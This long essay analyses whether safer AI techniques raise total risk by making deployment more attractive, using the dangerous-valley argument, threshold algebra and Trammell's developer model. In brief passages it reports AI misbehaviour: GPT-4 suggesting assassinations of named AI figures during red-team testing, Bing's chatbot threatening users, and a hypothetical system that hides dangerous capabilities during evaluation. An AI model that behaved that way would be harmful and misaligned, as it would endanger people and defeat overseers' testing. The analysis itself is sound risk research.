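# Can safer AI techniques raise overall risk by making deployment more attractive?

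## What the claim says and what must be known to test it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each unit of an activity less dangerous. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. Hedlund, who surveyed the research for *Injury Prevention*, writes that under this hypothesis people "use up" the extra safety through riskier actions. In AI, the activity is deployment, which means releasing a system to the public or to a few chosen customers, or running it inside the company that built it. A new safety technique might persuade a developer to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, or to build a more capable one. If that response is large enough, total risk rises even though each system is safer than before.

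Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through the first part of this sequence in the spring of 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others, and said it did not plan a general release. It said wider use of such models would have to wait for better safeguards, which are measures added to a system to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, filters on requests or restricted access. When Anthropic widened the programme, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards.

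On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of model as the Preview, and the company says its abilities match or slightly exceed the Preview's. It differs in having classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. In a public bounty, people had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break these safeguards without finding a universal method, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing.

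A developer held back a release, improved its safeguards, and then went ahead. We cannot tell from this sequence of events alone whether the world became more dangerous as a result.

The full claim is a chain. A technique lowers the danger of each use; someone who was holding back now deploys, or builds something more capable; and the added exposure outweighs the gain. In the crudest version, total risk is the danger per use, $d$, multiplied by the amount of use, $n$. If the technique takes $d_0$ down to $d_1$ and the developer responds by taking $n_0$ up to $n_1$, total risk rises when

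$$\frac{n_1}{n_0} > \frac{d_0}{d_1}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a safeguard makes each use of a system 100 times less dangerous. If use then grows 50-fold, total risk halves. This is partial compensation, because the extra use cancels some of the safety gain. Growth of 100-fold cancels all of it (full compensation), and growth of 1,000-fold raises risk to ten times its original level (more-than-full compensation). Real cases are more complicated. The members of the public who got Fable 5 differ from the vetted security teams who had the Preview, and a more capable system can also make each accident worse.

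If nobody was using a system before, $n_0$ is zero, and any deployment raises the risk from that system. The same is true of every useful machine, including aeroplanes, and it is not much of an objection to any of them. The argument counts against a safety technique only if deploying the system is bad for society on balance and the developer has reason to deploy it anyway.

### Where the idea comes from

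Economists call the general phenomenon the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset new car-safety rules by driving more dangerously. Opponents of compulsory safety equipment on trains were already using the argument in the nineteenth century.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on the risk of human extinction from AI, presented a version of this claim to AI safety researchers in December 2023. Krueger (2023) called it the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Alignment is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends, and Krueger argues that people have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system starts to do useful things and the incentive to deploy it becomes very large, even though people still do not know how it does them or whether they can trust it.

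Krueger argues that a developer would give in to that incentive because extinction risk is an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people other than the one who makes it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With some eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths. The owner personally faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a risk people take for far smaller rewards. Krueger said that he would like to think he would refuse, but that if such systems exist "we're probably all going to die very quickly", presumably because not everyone would refuse.

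In the same month, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) set out the idea step by step in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They called it the "dangerous valley problem" and thanked Krueger for improving their understanding of it. At very low alignment, a catastrophe is so likely that even a wholly selfish developer would not deploy the system, since the catastrophe would hurt the developer too. At very high alignment, the developer deploys and little goes wrong. The valley is the range in between, where deployment is in the developer's interest but not in society's. Alignment work that only brings a system up to this range makes matters worse. They note that this is a case of risk compensation, and cite earlier discussions of it by Stafford and colleagues (2022) for AI and by Reynolds (2014) for climate engineering.

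Krueger and the valley paper reach the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. In the paper, deployment becomes attractive mainly because the developer has less to fear, while in Krueger's talk it is because the system has become more useful. Only the paper's mechanism is risk compensation in the strict sense, and it requires a developer that was afraid to begin with. A company that never considered catastrophe has no caution to relax, but it will still release a product once the product works.

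The two reasons are hard to separate because the same techniques often supply both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers have used it both to improve models' summaries of text and to make models decline harmful requests. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, simply continued whatever text it received, so users needed skill to get useful work out of it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* recounts how alignment techniques turned that ability into a product that anyone could use.

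Sometimes the two effects can be observed separately. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF in two rounds, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who tried the model between the rounds while posing as an anti-AI radical. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI, naming them and giving reasons for each. The helpfulness round had already made GPT-4 commercially valuable, but it wasn't fit to sell until after the harmlessness round.

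### Other ways for safety work to backfire

The dangerous valley is one of four problems that Guest and colleagues think could make alignment work counterproductive:

- Relative progress: alignment work may speed up the development of dangerous capabilities by more than it improves the safeguards against them.
- False sense of security: alignment work may lead decision-makers, or society at large, to believe that the risk is lower than it is.
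- Dangerous valley: better alignment may make a system worth deploying for its developer before it is safe enough to be worth deploying for society.
- Bad principal: if the owner of a system wants to do harm with it, better alignment gives that owner a better tool.

They order the list roughly by how much harm they expect from each problem, though they don't claim the ranking is rigorous. They put the valley below both relative progress and false security. They also think institutions can mitigate all of these problems well enough that supporting alignment work remains highly beneficial.

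People often confuse the claim that safer techniques raise risk by making deployment more attractive with related claims that require different evidence. One is the complaint that safety research speeds up capability research. Poli and colleagues, who designed a model architecture for handling longer texts in 2023, wrote that they could not have done it without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's inner workings. If that made AI more dangerous, it did so by giving engineers an idea, not by making anyone feel safer. The two problems are connected in one way, because a developer that feels comfortable deploying more widely also earns more, and can spend the money on training a more capable model.

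The risk-compensation claim assumes that the technique works, that the developer is sincere, and that the added risk comes from the response to a real gain in safety. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint often called "safety-washing", that corporate safety work is meant more to look good than to reduce risk. Showing that a company's safety team does honest and effective work therefore does not refute the risk-compensation claim.

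The bad-principal problem arises when someone who means harm controls an obedient system. In the valley, by contrast, the developer doesn't want a catastrophe but accepts a higher chance of one than other people would. Perfect alignment would take society out of the valley, but it would also make a malicious owner as dangerous as that owner could be.

### Real and apparent gains, safeguards and designs

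A technique can improve how safe a system is, how safe it looks, or both. Guest and colleagues describe a case from 2017 in which a robot was supposed to grasp objects and human judges rated its attempts from camera images. The robot's manipulator ended up between the camera and the object, which fooled the judges into thinking it was grasping the object. A developer that deploys a system because of such a result takes on more exposure with no gain in safety. This is worse than ordinary risk compensation, in which the safety gain is real. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that uncertainty about whether a system is safe or only looks safe affects the whole field: when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company, because nobody has a convincing way to prove alignment.

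An improvement can also make current systems safer while misleading people about the safety of future ones. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users. RLHF could apparently have made it less blatantly misaligned, yet Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft failed to fix it. The episode did little damage and alerted many people to a problem that the same fix might not solve in stronger systems. Whether a technique helps depends largely on whether decision-makers can recognise the problems it leaves unsolved.

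It also matters whether the technique is an addition to an existing system or a whole design that is safer than its rivals. Fable 5's classifiers are an addition that changed what the company was willing to do with a kind of model it already had, so the natural comparison is between release with the safeguard and no general release. A safer design enters a market in which people already use other designs. Some of its customers will be new, and their use adds exposure, but others will have switched from something more dangerous, which lowers their risk. The argument is therefore weaker against a safer design, because it has to show that the risk added by new use outweighs the risk removed by switching.

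An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. It gives decision-makers information but leaves the system as dangerous as it was, so it is neither an addition nor a design. Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because tests had shown a large increase in capabilities. Evaluations can also falsely reassure people, but a bad result restrains deployment, so the claim doesn't fit them well.

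### Who decides, and about what

One person rarely decides alone whether to deploy an AI system. Company leaders now make most of these decisions, but regulators can block or permit deployment where the law gives them that power, and states can deploy their own systems, for instance in their armed forces. Anthropic said it was planning the wider release of Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, in consultation with the US government. Guest and colleagues apply the valley to anyone with influence over the decision, including researchers and members of the public who pressure developers. A technique that doesn't change a company's plans could still lead a regulator to drop an objection.

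A sufficiently capable system might cause harm before release, during training or while only the developer's own staff are using it. Guest and colleagues conclude that there is a second valley at the point where a developer chooses whether to start or continue a training run. A safety technique can encourage a dangerous training run that never leads to a release, which a count of public releases would miss. But if a developer is going to train and use a system internally regardless, the baseline exposure is well above zero, and making that system safer has a benefit that no later release can entirely erase.

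### What an assessor has to find out

Guest and colleagues advise anyone who funds alignment work to ask how far it would reduce accident and misuse risks, how far it would increase them, and whether anything could offset the increase. For risk compensation in particular, those questions need breaking down further:

1. What chance of catastrophe would the developer accept in return for deploying, what chance would society accept, and does the technique move the system into the gap between them?
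2. How much is the developer holding back because of safety, and how much more would it deploy or build if each use became less dangerous?
3. What would its competitors do in response?
4. Does the technique fix the problems that decision-makers believe it fixes?
5. How large has the response been in fields where researchers have measured it, such as road safety, and how similar are those fields to AI?
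6. Have AI developers actually released systems because of new safeguards, and what would they have done without them?
7. Is the work in question of a kind that makes deployment more attractive, or does it mainly show people where the danger is?
8. What could a funder, a developer or a government pair with the technique, such as a licence requirement or a limit on capability, to keep the response small?

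## Comparing the developer's risk limit with society's

Suppose a developer has finished a system and must decide whether to deploy it. If deployment goes well, the developer gains an amount $G$. If deployment ends in catastrophe, the developer loses $L$. Leaving the system on the shelf brings neither. When the probability of catastrophe is $p$, the expected value of deploying is

$$(1-p)G - pL = G - p(G+L),$$

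which is positive only when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the developer's risk limit, the highest chance of catastrophe at which it would still deploy. Society's limit comes from the same formula, with everyone's gains and losses in place of the developer's.

The algebra comes from medicine, where doctors can use it to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer. The doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing "the patient has the disease" with "deployment goes well" gives the rule above. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that few doctors use the model, because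 its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. Similarly, a calculated limit for an AI developer shows what would serve the developer's interests, but real companies may do something else.

### An example with numbers

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the developer gains 10 if all goes well and loses 90 in a catastrophe, so its risk limit is 10%. Suppose society as a whole gains 20 or loses 1,980, so its limit is 1%. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, the expected value of deployment is $10 - 100p$ for the developer and $20 - 2{,}000p$ for society.

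| Chance of catastrophe | Value of deployment to the developer | Does it deploy? | Value of deployment to society | What society ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | −2 | No | −220 | 0 |
| 9% | +1 | Yes | −160 | −160 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −80 | −80 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Yes | +10 | +10 |

A technique that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 5% makes the system safer, but it also leads the developer to deploy a system that nobody would have deployed otherwise, which gives society an expected loss of 80. A better technique that cuts the chance from 12% to 0.5% leaves society 10 better off in expectation. If the chance had started at 9%, the developer would have deployed the system anyway, so cutting it to 5% would reduce society's expected loss from 160 to 80.

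As the chance of catastrophe falls from 12%, nothing changes for society until it reaches 10%, when the developer starts to deploy and society's position drops from 0 to −180. Every further reduction in risk improves society's position. The worst systems for society are therefore those that have only just become safe enough for their developers to deploy. A safety technique does harm only if it lowers a system's risk from above the developer's limit to a level between the developer's limit and society's.

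### Why the two limits differ

The range between 1% and 10% in this example is the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues described. Above 10%, the developer wouldn't deploy the system, and below 1%, the risk is within society's limit. They add that a developer has reason to hold back a very badly aligned system even without fearing a catastrophe, because the system probably wouldn't be useful.

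They attribute the valley to externalities, but an externality alone isn't enough to create it. If the developer received half of the benefits and suffered half of the harm, its limit would equal society's, because halving both $G$ and $L$ leaves $G/(G+L)$ unchanged. The valley appears when the developer keeps a larger share of the benefits than it bears of the harm. In the example, it keeps half of the benefits and bears one twenty-second of the loss.

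Guest and colleagues think real developers may be in this position, though they did not try to measure either share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reasons to expect it. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses AI to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not.

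Human extinction is the extreme case. Krueger's owner stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If each life is valued at a hypothetical $10 million, the owner's own expected loss is $10, while the expected loss to all eight billion people is $80 billion. Society could accept a chance of at most about one in 80 million in return for a billion dollars, so this system is about 80 times too dangerous. The gap would still be wide if the public gained ten times as much from the system as its owner.

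The developer's risk limit can also be lower than society's. If customers keep nearly all of the benefit, the developer might gain only 0.5 from a success while still losing 90 in a catastrophe. Its limit is then about 0.55%, below society's 1%, so it will shelve some systems that society would want deployed. In that case, a technique that makes deployment more attractive to the developer benefits society.

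Two economic models arrive at a gap between private and social limits by other routes. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two rivals who are each trying to deploy a very powerful system first. The system is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to deploy. With probability $\pi$ it is safe, and otherwise both rivals lose $D$. If the winner takes everything, a deployer that counts its own loss in full should wait until

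$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

whereas a planner acting for both rivals should wait until

$$V > \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

So a deployer can take its own ruin entirely seriously and still deploy too early. The difference between the two thresholds is $(1-\pi)D/\pi$, which shrinks to nothing as the system approaches perfect safety. The planner counts the loss only twice because Tan's world contains only two parties. Where many more people would suffer, the gap is correspondingly larger. (What happens when the rivals race each other is a separate matter, which needs competitors in the model.)

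Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting itself from hackers. Wider use brings in more revenue but also makes a data breach more likely and more costly. The firm's best level of deployment falls as the damage from a breach grows. If outsiders bear part of that damage, a planner who counts their losses will want less deployment than the firm chooses, or at most the same amount. The firm's limit can therefore differ from society's even without two features of the simple example, a yes-or-no choice about deployment and a world-ending harm.

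A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues assume the developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk, but note that it may not, since people disagree about how a large accident might happen and how well alignment techniques will hold up. In the example, suppose a developer cares about everyone equally and so shares society's limit of 1%. It believes a new technique has brought the chance of catastrophe down to 0.5%, but the true figure is 5%. It deploys because its estimate is below the limit, and the expected result is the same −80.

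In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel describes a scenario set in 2035, in which companies have been holding back out of caution. One of them then tests a system far more advanced than anything previously deployed, because it believes it has removed the dangerous capabilities. The capabilities are still there but go unused during testing, and by the time the company understands the problem, it can no longer stop the harm. A case like this need not involve an externality, so aligning the developer's incentives with society's would not prevent it.

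### The ratio test

So far the developer's decision has been a certainty, but an outsider can at best guess how likely a company is to deploy. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities of deployment before and after the technique, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the probabilities of catastrophe if deployment happens. Total risk goes from $q_0p_0$ to $q_1p_1$. It rises only if

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} > \frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

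This is the earlier comparison between use and danger per use, with the chance of deployment in place of the amount of use. The technique that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 5% reduces it by a factor of 2.4. If it also raises the chance of deployment from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4, total risk rises from 2.4% to 4%. If it raises the chance of deployment only to 40%, total risk falls to 2%.

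It follows from the test that total risk cannot rise if $q_0$ was already at least $p_1/p_0$, because no probability can exceed 1. This threshold is about 42% for a cut from 12% to 5%, and about 4% for a cut to 0.5%. Anyone who thinks the developer was at least that likely to deploy anyway can rule out a rise in total risk without knowing how the developer will respond. I would treat this as the quickest check on a claim that some technique has backfired. However, it assumes a single yes-or-no decision about one system, and it cannot rule out a rise in risk if the developer responds by building something more capable.

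Public health researchers have used the same reasoning on nicotine. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of the tobacco report *Clearing the Smoke*, takes from MacCoun and Reuter (2001) the formula

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harmfulness per use} \times \text{intensity per user} \times \text{prevalence}.$$

For an AI system, prevalence would be the number of organisations that run it, and intensity would be how much work each hands over to it. According to the chapter, the three terms are not independent, because people who think a habit has become less harmful may take it up, do it more or fail to give it up.

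The estimates for nicotine are reassuring. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* assumes that a low-risk product is 1% as dangerous as smoking. For each smoker who switches to it, 99 people who didn't use nicotine would have to start using it before the population was worse off. Even if the product were 5% as dangerous, 19 people would have to start. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study of snus, a moist tobacco, which estimated that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take it up to cancel the gain from one smoker who switched.

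These results depend on many people already smoking. The safer product can displace much existing harm, and the number of non-smokers it can recruit is limited. A system that its developer is withholding may displace no existing harm. If $q_0$ is close to zero, even a very large safety gain can fail the ratio test.

Failing this test is not always bad. Suppose cutting the risk of deployment from 12% to 0.5% takes the developer from certainly not deploying to certainly deploying. Total risk rises from zero to 0.5%, but society is 10 units better off because a deployment that goes well has value. The two measures differ slightly even inside the valley. If the chance of deployment starts at 20% and the risk of deployment falls from 12% to 5%, total risk rises once the chance of deployment passes 48%, but society is worse off only once it passes 55%.

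### When the valley disappears

The argument fails in several situations. If the developer's limit is the same as society's, and it judges the risk correctly, it will wait until deployment is good for everyone. Licensing and liability rules are meant to make developers wait in this way. If the technique takes the risk from above the developer's limit to below society's, as the cut from 12% to 0.5% does, the system is never deployed at a risk between the two limits. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the technique can only help. A cut from 12% to 11% has no effect, because the developer still won't deploy.

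How often these exceptions apply depends on how far apart the limits are. In the example, a technique must make the system twelve times safer to bring its risk from 12% down to society's limit. With Krueger's figures, the gap is so large that it is hard to imagine any single technique reducing risk by that much. But a very wide gap also weakens the argument that safer techniques raise overall risk. A developer that bears almost none of the harm will accept almost any risk, so fear of catastrophe isn't what stops it from deploying its systems, and a safety technique would remove little restraint. The problem is worst when the developer worries enough to hold a system back, but less than everybody else would want it to.

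The simple model also treats $G$ and $L$ as fixed while $p$ changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress the equivalent condition in medicine, where the classic threshold works only if the value of each outcome doesn't depend on its probability. AI techniques often violate this condition because they make systems more useful as well as safer. Suppose a technique leaves the chance of catastrophe at 12% but raises the developer's gain from 10 to 15. The developer's limit rises to 14.3%, so it deploys the system even though the system is no safer than before. Krueger emphasised this route to deployment. Someone assessing a technique like RLHF has to estimate how much it changes both the limit and the risk.

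### Is a small step still worth taking?

Most research proceeds by small steps, and a technique that lowers a system's risk to 0.5% may depend on an earlier one that only lowered it to 5%. Rejecting every technique that brings risk within the developer's limit but not society's would prevent researchers from ever developing the techniques that meet both.

Suppose that without the first step the developer never deploys, and that after it there is a probability $s$ that the second step arrives before the developer goes ahead. Society then ends up with +10 with probability $s$ and −80 otherwise. The first step is worth taking only if

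$$10s - 80(1-s) > 0,$$

which requires $s$ to be above 8/9, or about 89%. That is a demanding condition. It may also be hard to meet in practice. A commenter in the online discussion *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?* worries about an "alignment uncanny valley", in which models fail rarely enough that people are tempted to trust them with sensitive tasks, while nobody can reliably drive the failure rate towards zero.

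The calculation changes a lot if a developer can reverse deployment. If we treat the figures as annual values and the system spends one year at 5% risk before the second step lowers it to 0.5%, society needs about nine years at the lower risk to make up for that year, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe cuts them short. If the system spends only a month at the higher risk, less than a year is enough. A researcher who expects the next step soon therefore has much better grounds for publishing the first one than someone who has no idea what comes next.

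It also matters whether the developer's restraint would have lasted. In the example, if all the gains from AI rise by half for unrelated reasons, the developer will deploy at 12% with or without the technique. Society's expected loss is then about 211 if nobody took the first step and about 71 if somebody did. I think this is the best reply to the demand for an 89% chance, because that demand assumes the developer would wait forever.

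Garfinkel is more optimistic about incomplete protection in general. He expects the risk of catastrophe to rise and then, if the world avoids one for long enough, to fall back towards zero. He thinks that even measures that are far from sufficient can lower the peak or make the risk fall sooner. His examples include voluntary moratoriums, strict liability and moderately reliable evaluations. These mostly restrain or inform developers and don't make a dangerous system more attractive to deploy, so they give only limited support to the idea that small steps in alignment reduce risk.

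### When holding back has a cost

The example gave a value of zero to not deploying. If holding back costs society an amount $K$, because people go without a medicine or a defence that the system would have provided, society's limit becomes

$$p < \frac{G+K}{G+L}.$$

With $K = 100$, society's limit rises from 1% to 6%. Deployment at 5% still has an expected value of −80, but waiting now has a value of −100, so the technique does some good instead of harm. The developer may also be worse off if it waits. If it loses 5 by waiting, its limit rises from 10% to 15%, and it would have deployed at 12% even without the technique.

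A developer has an extra incentive to deploy first if it believes its rival is less careful. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If the developer rates its own chance of deploying safely at $\pi_{\text{self}}$ and its rival's at $\pi_{\text{rival}}$, its additional gain from deploying first is $D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$. In the example, if the rival would otherwise deploy at 9% risk, society faces −160 instead of 0, so a system at 5% looks like an improvement. It is one only if it keeps the rival's system off the market and the developer is right about who is more careful, which every developer in a race can believe of itself. Because the premium grows with $D$, Tan concludes that the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest incentive to hurry.

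Tan argues that when the danger is existential, it is better to err on the side of waiting, because the gains lost to delay are finite and recoverable, unlike ruin. That is reasonable for economic growth but less so for patients who die during the delay. At Krueger's one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected death toll from deployment is about 8,000. If a medical system would save 10,000 people in a year, delaying it by that year would lose more lives than the delay could save. At a 1% chance of extinction, the expected toll is 80 million, and it is hard to see how one system could save that many people in a year.

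## Working out how one developer responds to safer technology

The developer in the last section had a finished system and could only release it or shelve it. Real developers also choose how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell, models how a single developer would make these choices. In his basic model, safety work by outsiders usually makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the developer understands the risk perfectly and makes no mistakes. Trammell says he doesn't know whether risk compensation is a big deal in AI, and offers the model to help people who know the field think it through.

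### The developer's choice

Let $S$ be the amount of safety work and $C$ the capability level, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it. A deployed system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or is safe. The developer's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and $C+k$ otherwise, where $k$ is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe.

Trammell measures $C$ by its value to the developer, so one more unit of $C$ is whatever increase in power or use gives the developer one more unit of utility. He also assumes that $C$ can grow without limit, which turns out to matter a lot. The probability of survival is

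$$P = e^{-C/S}.$$

Survival is certain when $C$ is zero. It becomes less likely as $C$ rises, and more likely as $S$ rises if $C$ stays the same. Outsiders choose $S$ first, and the developer then chooses $C$ to maximise its expected utility,

$$e^{-C/S}(C+k).$$

A little more capability increases the developer's utility after survival at a proportional rate of $1/(C+k)$ and reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of $1/S$. The developer keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal. In calculus, the derivative of expected utility is

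$$e^{-C/S}\left(1-\frac{C+k}{S}\right),$$

which is positive when $C$ is below $S-k$ and negative when it is above. The best choice is therefore $C=S-k$, or zero if $S$ is smaller than $k$. Putting $C=S-k$ back into the survival formula gives

$$P = e^{-(1-k/S)}.$$

When $k=1$ and there is one unit of safety work, the developer chooses $C=0$ and survival is certain. With two units, it chooses $C=1$ and the chance of survival drops to 0.61. With four, it chooses $C=3$ and the chance is 0.47. Going from two units of safety work to four halves the danger of each unit of capability, but the developer triples the capability, which is more-than-full compensation.

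The developer's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89 even as the chance of survival falls, because in the developer's own calculation the benefits of a more capable system outweigh the extra risk.

### What life without AI is worth

The result depends on the sign of $k$. If $k$ is positive, the developer prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe. It builds nothing dangerous while $S$ is below $k$, but once $S$ has passed $k$, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. In Trammell's example, with $S=0.01$, even a capability level of 0.1 would leave a survival chance of $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000.

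If $k$ is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. It then compensates fully for safer technology by setting $C=S$, so the chance of survival is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does.

Safety work raises the chance of survival only if $k$ is negative, meaning the developer would rather risk catastrophe than live without AI. With $k=-1$, survival rises from 14% at $S=1$ to 29% at $S=4$. Trammell considers a positive $k$ more typical, and that must be right for the people who run a company. But a company close to bankruptcy might behave as if $k$ were near zero, because failing to deploy would also end the company.

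At $S=4$, a developer with $k=2$ is safer than one with $k=1$. It chooses a lower capability level, and its chance of survival is 61% instead of 47%. But if safety work then doubles to 8, its chance of survival falls by about 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for the developer with $k=1$, because it has more caution to give up.

### When capability reaches a limit

At any given time, the value a developer can get from a technology is limited and more capability costs money, so at some point the developer wouldn't want more even if it were perfectly safe. Trammell therefore adds a maximum capability, $\bar C$. The developer's choice is the same as before until $S$ reaches $\bar C+k$. After that, $C$ stays at $\bar C$, so increases in $C$ no longer offset further safety work.

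The table compares the two versions for $k=1$ and a maximum of 3.

| Safety work, $S$ | Capability without a limit | Chance of survival without a limit | Capability with a limit of 3 | Chance of survival with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

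With the limit, the chance of survival falls until $S$ reaches 4 and then slowly recovers. It takes six units of safety work to get back to the 61% chance that two units gave, and no finite amount makes survival certain, as it is when there is no dangerous AI.

Trammell's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flight worth attempting. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little reason to respond by taking more risks, since even the most reckless flying would offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. The example fits the curve only loosely,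 because the first half describes the total number of crashes and the second half describes the rate per flight.

The lowest point of the U is easy to find. It comes where the developer first reaches the maximum, at $S=\bar C+k$, and the chance of survival there is

$$e^{-\bar C/(\bar C+k)}.$$

With a maximum of 3, this is 47% for $k=1$, 79% for $k=10$, and 97% for $k=100$. So safety work does much less damage if AI offers only a modest improvement on a life that is already good.

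Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a related problem, in which a planner decides for a whole society whether to accept a risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. The decision depends heavily on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When this is above one, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI would speed up growth. At one or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the promised growth rate makes a large difference. In the utility function economists normally use, risk aversion above one also puts an upper limit on the value of consumption, however rich people become. A developer with such preferences would have a finite $\bar C$ even if the technology had no limits. A company competing for an enormous market might have different preferences.

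Trammell isn't satisfied with the sudden stop at the maximum. He thinks making planes 1% safer would probably make pilots a little more careless, though not 1% more. If the value of extra capability tapers off gradually, the developer always remains slightly below the maximum and has some room to compensate. The response would then fade gradually as $S$ grows.

### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to someone shopping for carrots and potatoes. If a government funds better carrot-farming technology, so that land that used to grow one carrot now grows 1.2, carrots become cheaper relative to potatoes. The shopper will probably buy at least as many carrots as before, but she may buy more or fewer potatoes, depending on whether she likes to eat the two together or substitutes one for the other.

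The developer values both capability and survival, and must give up some of one to get more of the other. If it insists on a 90% chance of survival, it can have a capability level of about 0.21 when $S=2$ and 0.42 when $S=4$. For any given chance of survival, twice the safety work permits twice the capability. Safety work therefore changes the developer's options exactly as a cut in the price of one good changes a consumer's. The good that becomes easier to get is capability, even if the safety work was meant to make the developer choose more survival.

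When $k=0$, the developer responds to safer technology by choosing more capability and keeping the same chance of survival. When $k$ is positive, capability and survival are closer substitutes. A developer that got most of its utility from survival, because capability was too risky, then gives up some survival for more capability once the technology makes capability less risky.

This interpretation doesn't require the exact formula $e^{-C/S}$. It holds whenever an increase in safety work from $S$ to $S'$ has the same effect as stretching the survival curve sideways, so that for some number $m$,

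$$P(C,S)=P(mC,S') \quad \text{for every } C.$$

The number $m$ can depend on $S$ and $S'$ but not on $C$. For $e^{-C/S}$ it is simply $S'/S$. Trammell gives another function that meets the condition with the same $m$:

$$P=\frac{S}{C+S}.$$

He writes that all his results hold for this function too. The price interpretation still holds, but the formula $C=S-k$ does not. With this function, expected utility is $S(C+k)/(C+S)$, and its derivative has the same sign as $S-k$ at every level of $C$. A developer with no limit on capability would therefore choose zero capability when $S$ is below $k$ and as much as possible when $S$ is above $k$. The chance of survival falls too slowly at high capability to make the developer stop anywhere in between.

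With $k=1$ and a maximum of 3, survival drops from 100% to 25% as $S$ passes 1. It then keeps rising with $S$, to 40% at $S=2$, 57% at $S=4$ and 91% at $S=30$. All of the damage happens when the developer starts to deploy, as in the last section's yes-or-no example. Safety work between $S=2$ and $S=4$ is therefore helpful under this function and harmful under the other, although both meet Trammell's condition. To tell which case applies, an assessor would need to know the shape of the survival curve, which nobody has measured.

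A commenter on Trammell's post also objected that some useful AI applications pose no risk of existential catastrophe, whereas under $e^{-C/S}$ any increase in capability adds risk. Trammell replied that $C=0$ can stand for the highest capability level at which survival is still certain. He also checked a curve that starts flat, $P=1-C^2/S$. With $k=0$, the developer chooses $C=\sqrt{S/3}$ and the chance of survival is always two-thirds, so compensation is again full. With $k=1$, safety work still lowers the chance of survival, from 89% at $S=1$ to 78% at $S=8$, but this is a smaller drop than with the original formula.

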